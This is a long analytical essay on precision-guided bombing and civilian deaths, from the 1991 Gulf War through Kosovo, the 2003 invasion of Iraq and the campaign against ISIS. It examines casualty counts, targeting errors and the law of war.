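After the Amiriyah bombing, and because of it, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, began reviewing proposed targets in Baghdad himself, with Washington watching closely. The F-117s attacked few places in the centre of the city during the last two weeks of the war.

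### The power grid and the deaths that followed

The bombing of Iraq's electricity system was among the campaign's clearest successes. GAO lists the collapse of the national grid among the dramatic results of the air war. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* found that the attacks put almost 88% of the country's generating capacity out of use by damaging plants or cutting them off from the grid.

Iraq could generate about 9,500 megawatts at 19 main stations, nearly twice what it needed at peak. The planners wanted to cut off the country's power without causing damage that would take years to repair. They intended crews to hit the transformers and switching yards, which are quicker to replace, and to spare the generator halls. Tomahawks scattered carbon fibres that short-circuited outdoor equipment. But the orders that reached the flying units often did not make the restriction clear, and crews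 bombed generator halls as well. B-52s with unguided bombs delivered a large share of the tonnage. So the "precision" of this campaign lay partly in choosing a few points on which everything else depended, an idea the Air Corps Tactical School had taught in the 1930s.

Iraq's water pumps and sewage plants ran on electricity. When the power failed, sewage flowed into the rivers people drank from, and hospitals lost electricity as patients with diarrhoeal disease arrived. A United Nations mission that visited in March 1991 reported "near-apocalyptic" damage to the country's infrastructure.

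The Washington Post reported in June 1991 that Colonel John Warden, who had drawn up the first plan for the air campaign, saw Iraq's loss of electricity as long-term leverage, since Saddam Hussein could not restore it without foreign help. Another planner told the paper that the attacks were meant to speed up the effect of economic sanctions. Other officers said they had wanted only to hamper the Iraqi military and had expected quick repairs.

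The death toll is much disputed. In May 1991 a Harvard team that had visited hospitals and water plants projected that at least 170,000 children under five would die within a year from the delayed effects of the crisis. The forecast was too high, or at least was never confirmed. *Effect of the Gulf War on Infant and Child Mortality in Iraq* (Ascherio et al., 1992) had better evidence, from interviews with mothers across the country about more than 16,000 children born since 1985. It found that child mortality after the war began was about three times its earlier level, and estimated 46,900 excess child deaths between January and August 1991. The demographer Beth Daponte (1993) estimated that the war's effects on health killed 111,000 people of all ages, while the fighting directly killed about 3,500 civilians.

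None of these figures isolates the effect of bombing power stations. Sanctions had cut off most imports since August 1990. After the ceasefire, Iraqi forces crushed uprisings in the south and north, and more than a million people fled. The survey's regional results suggest that the uprisings and flight had a large effect. Child mortality rose about fivefold in the north, where Kurdish families had fled into the mountains in winter, but by about 70% in Baghdad, which had also lost power and had no uprising on that scale. Sanctions must also account for some of the rise in Baghdad.

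Dyson and Cetorelli, in *Changing Views on Child Mortality and Economic Sanctions in Iraq* (2017), argued that the Iraqi government had manipulated a well-known 1999 survey of child mortality, and that surveys taken after 2003 show no major rise in child deaths after 1990. This undermines the largest claims about child deaths under sanctions. It is weaker evidence against a sharp rise lasting some months in 1991, which long-term averages would obscure. A cautious reading is that failed water and sanitation systems killed at least thousands of people, and quite possibly more civilians than the bombs killed directly.

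Counts of deaths per strike do not include those deaths. A bomb that destroys a transformer may kill nobody that day, and the strike would look harmless in a collateral damage estimate that covers only the blast.

### Must a state use the guided bombs it owns?

The recordings from Baghdad raised the legal question of whether an air force that can hit one building in a city may still use unguided bombs there. Human Rights Watch criticised the coalition for dropping unguided bombs in populated areas when it had guided ones. Some lawyers went further and argued for a general duty to use precision weapons. Stuart Belt, in *Missiles over Kosovo* (2000), thought that customary law was coming to require them in urban areas, since the states that owned them increasingly behaved as if it did.

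The more common view is that no rule obliges a country to use precision weapons merely because it has them. Danielle Infeld reached this conclusion soon after the war. Michael Schmitt, in *Precision Attack and International Humanitarian Law* (2005), worked from the duty to take feasible precautions when choosing the means of attack. "Feasible" usually means practicable in the circumstances, including military needs. Using a guided bomb may not be feasible if the bombs are scarce or a commander needs them for harder targets later in the war. In 1991, a commander might also have had no aircraft nearby that could drop one, or cloud might have covered the target.

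Opponents of a flat duty also object that it would bind rich states and leave poor ones free to bomb cities with whatever they had. The feasibility test weakens this objection because it has a similar effect, requiring more of better-equipped air forces, as Hanna argued about Vietnam.

In practice the two positions differ less than they seem to. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a ministry in a street of flats, the sky is clear, and a suitable aircraft is available with guided bombs to spare. Choosing unguided bombs to save money would be very hard to defend under either view. If cloud covers the city, the two views differ. A flat duty to use guided bombs forbids the attack until the weather clears. The feasibility test lets the commander consider unguided bombs, though the proportionality rule may still forbid them. As guided bombs became cheaper and began to work through cloud, commanders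 had fewer grounds for calling them infeasible. By the campaigns over Yugoslavia in 1999 and Iraq in 2003, commanders were using guided bombs far more freely.

Neither side's rule would have saved the people at Amiriyah, because the attackers had already chosen the most accurate bomb they had. The relevant duty was to do everything feasible to verify the target, which lawyers in this debate discussed much less. Article 57 does not quantify how sure a commander must be.

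## Yugoslavia in 1999 and Iraq in 2003

Bad weather stopped 412 of the F-117s' planned strikes in 1991, and afterwards the US armed forces wanted a bomb that could be guided through cloud. The result was the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that ground crews bolt to an ordinary bomb. Before release, the aircraft gives the bomb the latitude, longitude and height of the target. The kit's tail holds a receiver for the Global Positioning System (GPS), a set of American satellites that broadcast the time and their own positions. The receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. It needs at least four satellites because it must solve for four unknowns, its position in three dimensions and the error in its own clock. Gyroscopes and accelerometers track the bomb between fixes and take over if it loses the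 signal, while the fins steer it toward the coordinates.

Stern blames the loss of the space shuttle Challenger for years of delay in launching the GPS satellites, and dates the complete set to 1995. B-2 stealth bombers first dropped JDAMs in combat over Yugoslavia in 1999. The kit's published CEP is 13 metres, or about 43 feet. Laser-guided bombs had been more accurate than that over Vietnam, but only when the crew could see the target. A JDAM is as accurate through cloud, smoke or darkness as on a clear day, and the aircraft can turn away as soon as it has dropped the bomb.

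With a JDAM, nobody in the aircraft has to look at the target. The person who holds a laser on a building may notice that something is wrong, but a JDAM will hit the wrong building if it is given that building's coordinates.

### Seventy-eight days over Yugoslavia

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop Slobodan Milošević's forces from attacking the Albanian majority in the province of Kosovo. The campaign lasted 78 days. NATO aircraft flew 10,484 strike sorties and released 23,614 weapons, according to a review at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court.

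About a third of the bombs dropped on Yugoslavia were guided, according to figures in *Conduct of the Air War*, a chapter of Human Rights Watch's 2003 report *Off Target*. Stern calls Yugoslavia the first campaign with more guided than unguided weapons. That may be true of the early weeks, since the guided share fell toward the end as stocks ran low and NATO tried to save money.

After the war Human Rights Watch sent a team to 91 cities, towns and villages. It confirmed 90 incidents in which NATO bombs killed civilians, and put the dead at between 488 and 527. The Yugoslav government claimed at least 1,200 and as many as 5,000. It blamed NATO for 95 deaths at Dubrava prison, but Human Rights Watch found that the bombs had killed about 19 prisoners in the main attack, and that guards and security forces had shot at least 76 others afterwards. American officials undercounted, and spoke of only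 20 to 30 incidents in the whole war.

Twelve of the 90 incidents account for nearly two thirds of the deaths. Attacks on convoys, or on what pilots took to be troops in the field, were the deadliest. Cluster bombs, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, killed between 90 and 150 people. After one malfunctioned over the city of Niš, the White House quietly ordered American crews to stop using them. Human Rights Watch identified the weapon in only 28 of the 90 incidents, and 21 of those involved guided munitions. The data therefore can't be used to compare deaths per strike for guided and unguided bombs.

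The worst of the convoy attacks came on 14 April near Djakovica, in Kosovo. Pilots saw a line of burning villages and concluded that Serbian police were moving down the road setting fire to houses. Flying at 15,000 feet or higher to avoid anti-aircraft fire, they took the vehicles for military ones and attacked two convoys, using laser-guided bombs among other weapons. The vehicles included refugees' tractors, and 70 to 75 people died. NATO later said the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video but like military vehicles to the naked eye. NATO then told pilots not to attack military vehicles mixed in with civilian traffic.

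John Hamre, the American deputy defence secretary, told Congress that there had been 30 cases of unintended damage (Hamre, 1999, *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy*). In ten, the bomb destroyed its target but also killed civilians. In three, somebody had identified the wrong target, and in two the equipment had failed. The Pentagon could not yet explain 14. The remaining case was the bombing of the Chinese embassy.

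### The Chinese embassy

In March 1999 CIA officers proposed bombing the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought arms for the Yugoslav military. They had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, but a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates. None of the three maps they consulted showed the directorate.

An intelligence officer therefore worked out the position by a method that the army teaches for finding distant points on foot. According to the *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, the text of an American envoy's June 1999 statement to the Chinese government, he started from buildings whose addresses he knew, including two hotels, on a street about a mile to the east. He drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti and wrongly assumed that house numbers ran the same way along both streets. The building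 he identified was the Chinese embassy, some 300 metres from the directorate.

Several checks should have caught the mistake. Analysts looked for embassies, hospitals and schools near the coordinates, but every database still listed the Chinese embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away. The list of places not to strike did not help because its compilers had used the same outdated information. American headquarters in Europe compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those in the database, but an analyst had entered both from the same source, so the two were bound to agree. Satellite pictures showed no flag, and the collateral damage estimate found nothing sensitive in the area.

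One officer suspected an error, according to Tenet (1999), *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, the testimony of the CIA's director. The officer had heard of the target by chance and remembered that the directorate stood a block away. He called the task force in Naples on 4 May, and that evening he found information that supported his suspicion. He then left for a training course, and when he returned on 7 May he learned that the building was on that night's target list. He called Naples again, but the aircraft was already on its way, and the people he spoke to understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target, even if it wasn't the headquarters.

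A B-2 from Missouri dropped five 2,000-pound JDAMs. They hit the embassy, killed three Chinese journalists and injured at least 15 other people.

The CEP formula gives a rough idea of how much the bomb's accuracy mattered. If the embassy filled a circle 30 metres in radius, a bomb with a CEP of 13 metres aimed at the centre would have about a 97% chance of hitting it. An unguided bomb with the 400-foot CEP of the Vietnam years would have about a 4% chance. Five of them would have about a 19% chance of hitting it at least once, so they would probably have missed the embassy and hit neighbouring buildings.

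Hamre told Congress that the system had worked for 99.9% of targets, since this was the only one of 900 that officials had put in the wrong place. That figure is too high because it leaves out the three cases of wrong identification that he reported and the 14 he could not explain. The embassy also belonged to a powerful state that demanded an answer. If the officer's lines had led to an ordinary office block, Washington might never have learned of the error.

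The CIA's role made the mistake more likely. Tenet testified that the agency did not normally put together target packages by itself and had no written procedure for doing so. *Time*'s *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* reported that this was the only target the CIA had selected in the campaign, and that the agency later found an accurate map in its own files. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reported that Tenet had issued a secret document two months before the strike, warning that the databases needed constant upkeep that could not wait for a crisis. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers, and the United States paid China $28 million and the victims $4.5 million.

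At the same hearing Porter Goss, who chaired the committee, asked whether smart bombs without good intelligence were really "dumb bombs".

### The train at Grdelica

Late in the morning of 12 April, an American crew attacked a railway bridge over the gorge at Grdelica, in southern Serbia, releasing a guided bomb from several miles away. As the bomb neared the bridge, a passenger train came into view, and the bomb cut one of its coaches in half. The crew saw that the bridge was still standing, flew round again and aimed at its other end. By then the train had slid forward and smoke covered the bridge, and the second bomb hit the train too. The attack killed at least ten people.

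The first bomb was neither an aiming error nor a target error, because it went where the crew aimed it and the bridge was a lawful target if, as NATO said, it carried military supplies. A train reached the bridge between the bomb's release and its impact. An estimate made beforehand could have allowed for this only if planners had checked when the trains ran. Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) argued that NATO should have first sent an aircraft over the line to look for trains.

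Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said the crew had less than a second to react, and he played the cockpit video to the press. German journalists later found that NATO had shown the video at three times its real speed. NATO's spokesman said analysts sped up the tapes to review them faster. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who wrote a technical study of the attack, thought the crew had much longer to react. The tribunal's reviewers accepted that the crew might have had up to seven or eight seconds.

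The second bomb is harder to excuse because the crew knew by then that there was a train on or near the bridge. Clark said the pilot "believed he still had to accomplish his mission". Amnesty International replied that the law requires an attacker to call off an attack when the expected civilian deaths become excessive, and that NATO had never argued that the bridge had to be destroyed at that moment.

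### The tribunal's review

In June 2000 a committee of the tribunal's prosecution office recommended that the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, not open an investigation into the bombing, and she agreed. The committee examined five incidents closely: the train, the Djakovica convoy, the embassy, the village of Korisa, where up to 87 people died, and the state television station in Belgrade. It thought that about 500 civilian deaths did not suggest a campaign aimed at causing heavy civilian casualties. It accepted that flying above 15,000 feet was lawful, and that crews using modern equipment had distinguished military from civilian objects in the vast majority of cases. It saw no reason to hold the B-2's crew responsible for coordinates that others had supplied. Its members disagreed about whether releasing the second bomb at Grdelica was reckless, but advised against an investigation.

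Judges in another of the tribunal's cases had suggested that repeated attacks of doubtful legality might together break the law, even if no single one clearly did. The committee did not think that lawful attacks could become a crime merely by accumulating. This agrees with the usual reading of proportionality, which sets no limit on the number of attacks.

Critics had good reason to doubt the committee's method. It worked only from documents, most of them public, and did not visit Yugoslavia or interview anyone who had directed or taken part in the bombing. It generally assumed that NATO's press statements were honest, although NATO had answered its questions about particular incidents only in general terms. Amnesty International (2000) noted that the committee did not explain why it expected trouble gathering evidence.

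NATO bombed the television station on 23 April, killing between 10 and 17 people. The station was back on the air in about three hours. The committee thought the attack was lawful if its purpose was to cut military communications, but doubted its legality if the purpose was to stop propaganda, which it concluded was a secondary aim. But NATO officials had told Amnesty International that propaganda was the reason for the strike, and the Pentagon's review of the war gave the same reason. Amnesty International called the attack a war crime. Human Rights Watch found violations of the law of war in the campaign but no war crimes.

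Del Ponte told IWPR, a news service that reported on the tribunal, that a prosecutor, unlike Amnesty International, needs evidence that will stand up in court "beyond reasonable doubt". This is a fair reason not to indict but a weaker reason not to investigate, since investigators collect the evidence.

### Estimating deaths before a strike

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003. Their aircraft used 29,199 bombs and other munitions, of which 19,948, or 68%, were guided. Human Rights Watch puts the figure at 19,040, or 65%, because it doesn't count guided cluster bombs as precise. In the 1991 Gulf War the share was only 8%, although the coalition used slightly more guided weapons then than in 2003. The share rose because the coalition used far fewer unguided bombs.

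By 2003 American planners estimated collateral damage for almost every target they chose in advance. Software modelled how a given bomb's blast and fragments would affect the surrounding buildings, and planners considered who was likely to be there at that hour. They could then rerun the estimate with a smaller bomb, a delayed fuse that let the bomb burst below ground, another angle of approach or a night attack. If the estimate exceeded 30 civilian casualties, Rumsfeld reportedly had to approve the strike himself. One senior officer told Human Rights Watch that planners had started with more than 11,000 aim points and dropped or changed many of them. They took the last 24 to 28 with high estimates to President Bush, and crews struck 20.

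The threshold of 30 determined who had to approve a strike, but did not forbid any. It applied to each strike separately, so fifty strikes with an estimate of 29 casualties each could have caused 1,450 casualties without any of them needing Rumsfeld's approval. The software's estimates also depended on the target being correctly identified and located. In Belgrade, the estimate had shown no sensitive buildings near the embassy, and at Amiriyah in 1991, the planners did not know that hundreds of people were asleep inside.

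Human Rights Watch, which spent a month investigating in Iraq, thought the process had worked well for targets chosen in advance. It found that the bombing had done little harm to civilians in most cases. The process failed for targets that came up suddenly.

### Fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders

The United States launched 50 air strikes against senior Iraqi leaders during the invasion, and none killed its intended target. Human Rights Watch investigated four of the strikes.

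| Place and date (2003) | Intended target | Weapons | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dura farm, Baghdad, 20 March | Saddam Hussein | four 2,000-pound guided bombs, up to 40 cruise missiles | 1 |
| Tuwaisi, Basra, 5 April | General Ali Hassan al-Majid | two bombs, probably 500-pound laser-guided | 17 |
| Mansur, Baghdad, 7 April | Saddam Hussein and perhaps his sons | four 2,000-pound JDAMs | about 18 |
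| Karrada, Baghdad, 8 April | Saddam's half-brother Watban | two bombs | 6 |

American intelligence often located the leaders through their Thuraya satellite phones, which contain a GPS chip. The manufacturer said the position was accurate to within 100 metres. A circle of that radius covers 31,400 square metres, enough for about a hundred houses at 300 square metres each. If the caller is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, a bomb aimed at its centre has about a 2% chance of landing within 15 metres of him. A perfectly accurate bomb would do no better, because nearly all the error is in the phone's reported position. Real positions are probably clustered nearer the centre, which would improve the odds somewhat.

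The intelligence had other weaknesses. A Thuraya works only outdoors with a clear view of the sky, so a caller was not inside the building when he used it. The Americans were tracking a phone and had to infer who held it. The Iraqis probably knew about the tracking, which American forces had used against al-Qaeda, and may have exploited it to mislead the Americans. Informants were meant to confirm the phone data, but they were wrong too. One reported that Saddam Hussein was in a bunker at the Dura farm, which had no bunker.

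In Mansur the bombs fell 45 minutes after the tip, and the Pentagon presented this speed as an achievement. A defence official told Human Rights Watch that the haste had left no time for an adequate damage estimate. Major General Stanley McChrystal said that the military had "essentially a hole in the ground" and didn't know who had been there. In Basra the crew probably used the smallest guided bomb then available. The first bomb missed by a few hundred metres, and the second destroyed the intended house and the family homes on either side. Seventeen people died, ten of them from one family. Al-Majid was not there, and troops captured him in August.

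The failures continued because nobody was tallying them. A senior officer called post-strike assessment "broken" because the war moved faster than the assessors could. The results alone were strong evidence that the strikes had little chance of success. If each strike had had even a 6% chance of killing its target, 50 failures in a row would have happened less than one time in twenty. Human Rights Watch urged the United States to stop such attacks until it had corrected the intelligence, and never to rely on a phone signal alone. It suggested using armed drones instead, because their operators could see whom they were about to hit.

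Its four cases can't give an average for all 50 strikes, because it looked for strikes that had killed civilians.

### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Stern writes that the bombing campaign that opened the Iraq war, called the most accurate in history, killed more people than the atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki together. In a January 2026 conversation with Bateman, he said that "within something like six months or a year" of the conflict, more civilians had died than in the two atomic bombings, and added that statistics vary. Keen's summary in *It's Always Exploding Somewhere* (2026) gives the period as "within a year".

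Estimates of the deaths from the two atomic bombs by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to about 210,000. To match the lower figure, the 29,199 weapons used in the invasion would have had to kill an average of nearly four people each. The counts of civilian deaths in the invasion are far smaller. The Associated Press documented 3,240 in the first month from about half of Iraq's hospitals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*, while the newspaper's own survey found at least 1,700 in Baghdad over five weeks. Iraq Body Count, a volunteer project that compiles civilian deaths from press, hospital and morgue reports, has about 7,300 up to 1 May 2003. All these figures include people killed by ground fire, and Human Rights Watch names ground-launched cluster munitions as a major cause. Conetta's 2003 estimate, which includes soldiers, is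 also far below the atomic bomb toll, at between 10,800 and 15,100 Iraqi deaths.

The claim about the first year is little better supported. Iraq Body Count recorded about 13,500 civilian deaths by March 2004. Its method misses deaths that nobody reported, so researchers also interviewed households and scaled up the results. A 2004 survey in *The Lancet* by Les Roberts and colleagues estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected without the war. A second *Lancet* survey, by Gilbert Burnham and colleagues in 2006, and the Iraq Family Health Survey, published in 2008, estimated violent deaths.

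| Estimate | Period from March 2003 | What it covers | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | to 1 May 2003 | reported violent deaths of civilians | about 7,300 |
| Iraq Body Count | first year | reported violent deaths of civilians | about 13,500 |
| Roberts and colleagues | about 18 months | excess deaths from all causes | 98,000 (8,000 to 194,000) |
| Iraq Family Health Survey | to June 2006 | violent deaths | 151,000 (104,000 to 223,000) |
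| Burnham and colleagues | to July 2006 | violent deaths | 601,000 (426,000 to 794,000) |

The 2004 survey comes closest to supporting Stern, but its central estimate is below 110,000 even after 18 months, and its range is too wide to be conclusive. By the middle of 2006 the war had probably killed more people than the lower estimate of 110,000 for the atomic bombs. By then, though, most of the violent deaths were from gunfire, and many were of Iraqis killed by other Iraqis. Burnham and colleagues attributed about 13% of violent deaths, or about 78,000, to air strikes. Their total is the highest in the table, and many researchers think it is far too high, but it still includes fewer than 110,000 air-strike deaths after more than three years.

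Stern's comparison is therefore wrong about the bombing but roughly right about the war. The comparison of the war still matters to his wider argument if leaders were more willing to invade because they expected accurate bombing to keep losses down.

### Deaths for each ton of bombs

Defenders of the two campaigns point out that the bombing killed few civilians by the standards of earlier wars. The Allies dropped roughly 1.4 million tons of bombs on Germany and killed some 300,000 civilians, or about 21 for every 100 tons. The first fire raid on Tokyo killed nearly 5,000 for every 100 tons. If NATO's weapons averaged half a ton, it dropped about 12,000 tons on Yugoslavia and killed about four civilians for every 100 tons.

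The defence is less secure for Iraq, because nobody has separated the deaths caused by air strikes during the invasion from the rest. On the same assumption about weight, the coalition dropped about 14,600 tons of bombs. If air strikes caused 3,000 of the 7,300 deaths in Iraq Body Count's tally, the number of deaths per ton would be about the same as in Germany. Human Rights Watch's field investigations suggest that the true number of air deaths was lower, but they cover only the places it visited.

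Deaths per ton is also a poor measure of what guidance does. Suppose 200 unguided bombs destroy a factory and kill 20 neighbours, while two guided bombs of the same weight destroy it and kill one. Guidance has saved 19 people, yet deaths per ton have risen fivefold. The figure also falls when bombs land on empty ground. The Gulf War of 1991 had about three deaths per 100 tons, slightly fewer than Yugoslavia, mainly because most of the bombs fell in the desert. Deaths per target would be a fairer measure, but it requires a list of strikes with the number killed in each, and no government published such a list for either war.

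Some of the improvement between the two campaigns came from rules and habits rather than better bombs. In Yugoslavia NATO aircraft hit several civilian convoys, while in Iraq Human Rights Watch knew of one civilian vehicle mistakenly hit from the air, a bus on a bridge about 100 miles from the Syrian border. Crews in Iraq bombed government buildings mostly at night, when few people were about, and largely avoided power stations. NATO had begun to adopt similar restrictions late in the Yugoslav campaign. After its aircraft killed civilians on a bridge in Varvarin in the middle of the day on 30 May 1999, the air commander told his pilots not to attack bridges in daylight, at weekends, on holidays or on market days.

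## Iraq, Syria and Yemen since 2014

About a third of the weapons that American and British aircraft dropped on Iraq in 2003 were unguided. In August 2014 an American-led coalition began bombing Islamic State (ISIS), an armed group that had captured much of northern Iraq and eastern Syria. The coalition used guided weapons almost exclusively, which made the campaign a much better test of what precision weapons could do. President Obama called it the most precise air campaign in history. By 2018 ISIS had lost nearly all its territory to local ground forces supported by coalition aircraft.

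Airwars' *US-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria* lists 14,886 strikes in Iraq and 19,904 in Syria. One strike could involve several weapons. Airwars reports that thirteen allies had dropped 28,578 bombs and missiles in 7,819 strikes by the end of October 2015, or about 3.7 per strike. At that rate, the whole campaign would have used about 127,000 weapons, more than four times as many as the 2003 invasion of Iraq did.

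The coalition accepts that it killed 1,475 civilians, while Airwars's latest estimate is between 8,264 and 13,360. That is one civilian death for every 24 strikes by the coalition's count, and one for every three or four by Airwars's.

Airwars grades local reports. Its main estimate includes a death only if the coalition has accepted responsibility for it, or if at least two credible sources reported it and coalition aircraft probably struck nearby. The estimate leaves out between 7,879 and 12,584 deaths that another force may have caused. Local sources can still mistake a fighter for a civilian or repeat a false claim.

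The coalition starts from its own records, and accepts a report only if it judges that a strike more likely than not harmed civilians. By the end of 2017 it had received 1,820 reports and accepted 220, according to CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East. In March 2022 the coalition announced that it had accepted ten of another 68 cases, with 18 dead. Airwars counted between 45 and 166 dead in the same incidents, Responsible Statecraft (2022) reported.

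Britain's figure is the hardest to believe. According to Airwars (2023), the Ministry of Defence accepts only one civilian death from over 4,300 British munitions, which by the ministry's own count killed more than 4,000 militants. At the coalition's official rate of roughly one civilian death for every 86 weapons, 4,300 munitions would have killed about 50 civilians.

### A house-to-house survey

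From October 2016, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal checked the official figures by going street by street through three places that ISIS had just lost: a crowded neighbourhood of East Mosul, the centre of the town of Qayyarah, and the small settlement of Shura. They compared satellite images from before and after the fighting and excluded buildings that people had demolished. At each site they looked for bomb fragments and traces of ISIS. They also interviewed hundreds of residents and checked each reported death with health officials, police or local administrators.

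One in five of the 103 air strikes in the sample had killed civilians. Khan told Democracy Now! (2017) that the coalition's figures at the time implied a rate of one strike in 157 for Iraq as a whole. The sampled strikes had killed 75 civilians, and the coalition had acknowledged none of those deaths.

If the 103 strikes were a random sample, the true rate would probably lie between 12% and 28%, and even 12% is about 19 times the official rate. But the sample came from three built-up places, while the coalition also bombed vehicles and positions in open country, so the survey's rate of one in five may be too high for the whole campaign. Other features of the survey pushed the rate down. In an interview for Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), the two reporters said that families of ISIS members had fled or were in camps, so the survey missed their dead. They had also worked in an area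 where a friendly tribe gave the coalition unusually good informants, and the sample ended before the heaviest fighting in West Mosul.

### The Pentagon's casualty files

After this survey, Khan studied the military's own assessments for the New York Times article *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021). The newspaper used records requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments, covering September 2014 to January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the 1,311 cases credible. Reporters visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. At 35 of the credible sites, they found both the exact point of impact and survivors or witnesses.

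The files explain much of the gap between the counts. In more than half of the rejected cases, assessors had found either no matching strike in their logs or too many possible matches, and the logs were often incomplete. Across the 1,311 assessments, investigators visited one site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. In January 2017 an officer dismissed a report of deaths at a funeral in Mosul because the logs listed no strike near the closest cemetery. The mourners had gathered at the dead man's house, and Khan found that eleven people had died there.

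When a journalist or aid group had already investigated on the ground, the military's death toll roughly matched theirs. In the other cases the military had deemed credible, the Times found nearly twice as many dead as the military had accepted. This undercount is much smaller than the six- to ninefold gap between the official total and Airwars' range, so most of the gap must come from incidents the coalition rejected or never examined.

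Khan also sorted the credible cases by what had gone wrong. The categories overlap, and "casualties" here means dead and injured civilians.

| What went wrong | In the Pentagon's files | At sites the Times visited |
|---|---|---|
| Took civilians for fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of cases, nearly a third of casualties |
| Failed to detect civilians | a fifth of cases | 37% of cases, nearly three quarters of casualties |
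| Bomb set off other explosives | nearly a third of casualties | half of casualties |
| Someone entered the area after release | more than half of cases, 10% of casualties | no figure |

The Times sample covers only 35 sites, so its 17% and 37% represent six and thirteen sites. One very deadly strike can also dominate the share of casualties. The direction of the difference still makes sense, because military reviewers relied on aerial video, which records a man who walks into the frame but not a family asleep indoors. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser, and a colleague had warned in 2018 that the military would undercount its misidentifications when it had few troops on the ground.

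### Errors before the bomb fell

Khan wrote that the bombs hit their targets with "near-unerring accuracy". A few missed, including at least one weapon in a 2016 strike in East Mosul that killed four civilians but not its target, an ISIS recruiter. Most of the failures Khan describes happened before the bombs were released.

In September 2015 coalition aircraft destroyed the neighbouring homes of Basim Razzo, an engineer in Mosul, and his brother. Razzo survived, but his wife, daughter, brother and nephew died. Analysts had watched the houses by drone, seen no women or children, and concluded that they were an ISIS headquarters, although many women rarely went outside under ISIS rule. The coalition then posted video of the strike online, describing it as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. Khan and Gopal chose the case because it should have been among the easiest to get right, since planners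 had weeks to prepare and needed unusually strong evidence to target a headquarters.

More video doesn't help an analyst who has already decided what it shows. In November 2016 a special operations team looking for an explosives factory north of Raqqa, Syria, decided that white bags in a walled compound held ammonium nitrate. It bombed a truck that had left the compound and saw what looked like secondary explosions. These seemed to confirm the theory, so the team bombed the compound too. Reviewers later concluded that the flashes were reflections from a nearby building and that the compound was probably a cotton gin. Khan found this kind of confirmation bias repeatedly.

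In other cases analysts didn't know civilians were there. In July 2016 special operations forces bombed three ISIS "staging areas" at Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, and reported 85 fighters dead. The Times found that the targets were houses where some 200 villagers went each night to shelter from the fighting, and that more than 120 of them had died. The military acknowledged between seven and 24 civilian deaths. Villagers told Khan that the drones overhead had reassured them, because they assumed the coalition knew they were there.

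Planners reworked their collateral damage estimate for a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, until it predicted no civilian deaths, the only figure the Dutch air force would accept. When Dutch aircraft bombed the factory in June 2015, the explosives inside also blew up and sent a visible shock wave more than 750 feet. As many as 70 people died, many of them from displaced families who had moved into empty buildings nearby. The estimate had not allowed for these families or for the second explosion.

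The coalition sometimes struck with too little intelligence. In March 2017 it bombed two supposed ISIS headquarters in the Syrian town of Tabqa based on single reports that were months old. Analysts had about one minute of video of one building and less than two minutes of the other. At least ten civilians died in these and two related strikes. Elsewhere, some checks for civilians lasted only eleven seconds, partly because there were too few drones. The Pentagon also had too few people to watch the video it did have, and in 2017 it began developing software for the job under the name Project Maven.

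### Mosul and Raqqa

The decision to fight ISIS from the air inside crowded cities also caused civilian deaths in the largest battles. Better intelligence could have reduced these deaths but not eliminated them. Iraqi forces took nine months, from October 2016 to July 2017, to recapture Mosul. The Associated Press estimated that between 9,000 and 11,000 civilians died there, and attributed at least 3,200 of the deaths to air strikes, artillery and mortar fire by Iraqi or coalition forces.

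Gopal blames part of the toll on the coalition's encirclement of the city, which left no way out and encouraged ISIS to hold residents hostage. Jim Mattis, then the US defence secretary, said in May 2017 that the aim was to stop foreign fighters from escaping and returning home. That military aim has to be weighed against the harm to the civilians trapped with them.

In December 2016 the United States also allowed more commanders near the front to approve strikes. Khan and Gopal found that civilian deaths in East Mosul rose within about two weeks, before the battle reached the denser western half. The fighting was also intensifying, so the rule change may not account for the whole rise. But the reporters documented cases in which aircraft destroyed a house to kill one or two snipers. On 17 March 2017 a strike on two snipers in West Mosul brought down a building where civilians were sheltering.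 The planners did not know about the civilians or a store of explosives. The United States later acknowledged 105 deaths, its largest admission of the campaign.

Kurdish-led forces with coalition air support captured Raqqa, the ISIS capital in Syria, in October 2017. Airwars and Amnesty International verified 641 civilian deaths there and estimated 1,600 in all, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022). One strike on a five-storey block killed at least 32 people sheltering in the basement, 20 of them children. A week later another strike killed 27 people in a nearby building, many of them relatives of the first victims.

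In 2022 the RAND Corporation published *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts*, a study commissioned by the Pentagon. Researchers interviewed more than 80 people, including commanders, pilots, aid workers and journalists, and read thousands of pages of strike logs and casualty assessments. They concluded that the encirclement of Raqqa had probably increased civilian harm. They also found that using air power to keep American troops out of the streets had moved risk from soldiers to civilians, as the Washington Examiner's *US and allies didn’t do enough to lessen civilian casualties* reports. RAND did not accuse anyone of breaking the law of war, and Military Times' *Pentagon policies don’t do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) quotes its finding that the Pentagon had followed policies stricter than the law.

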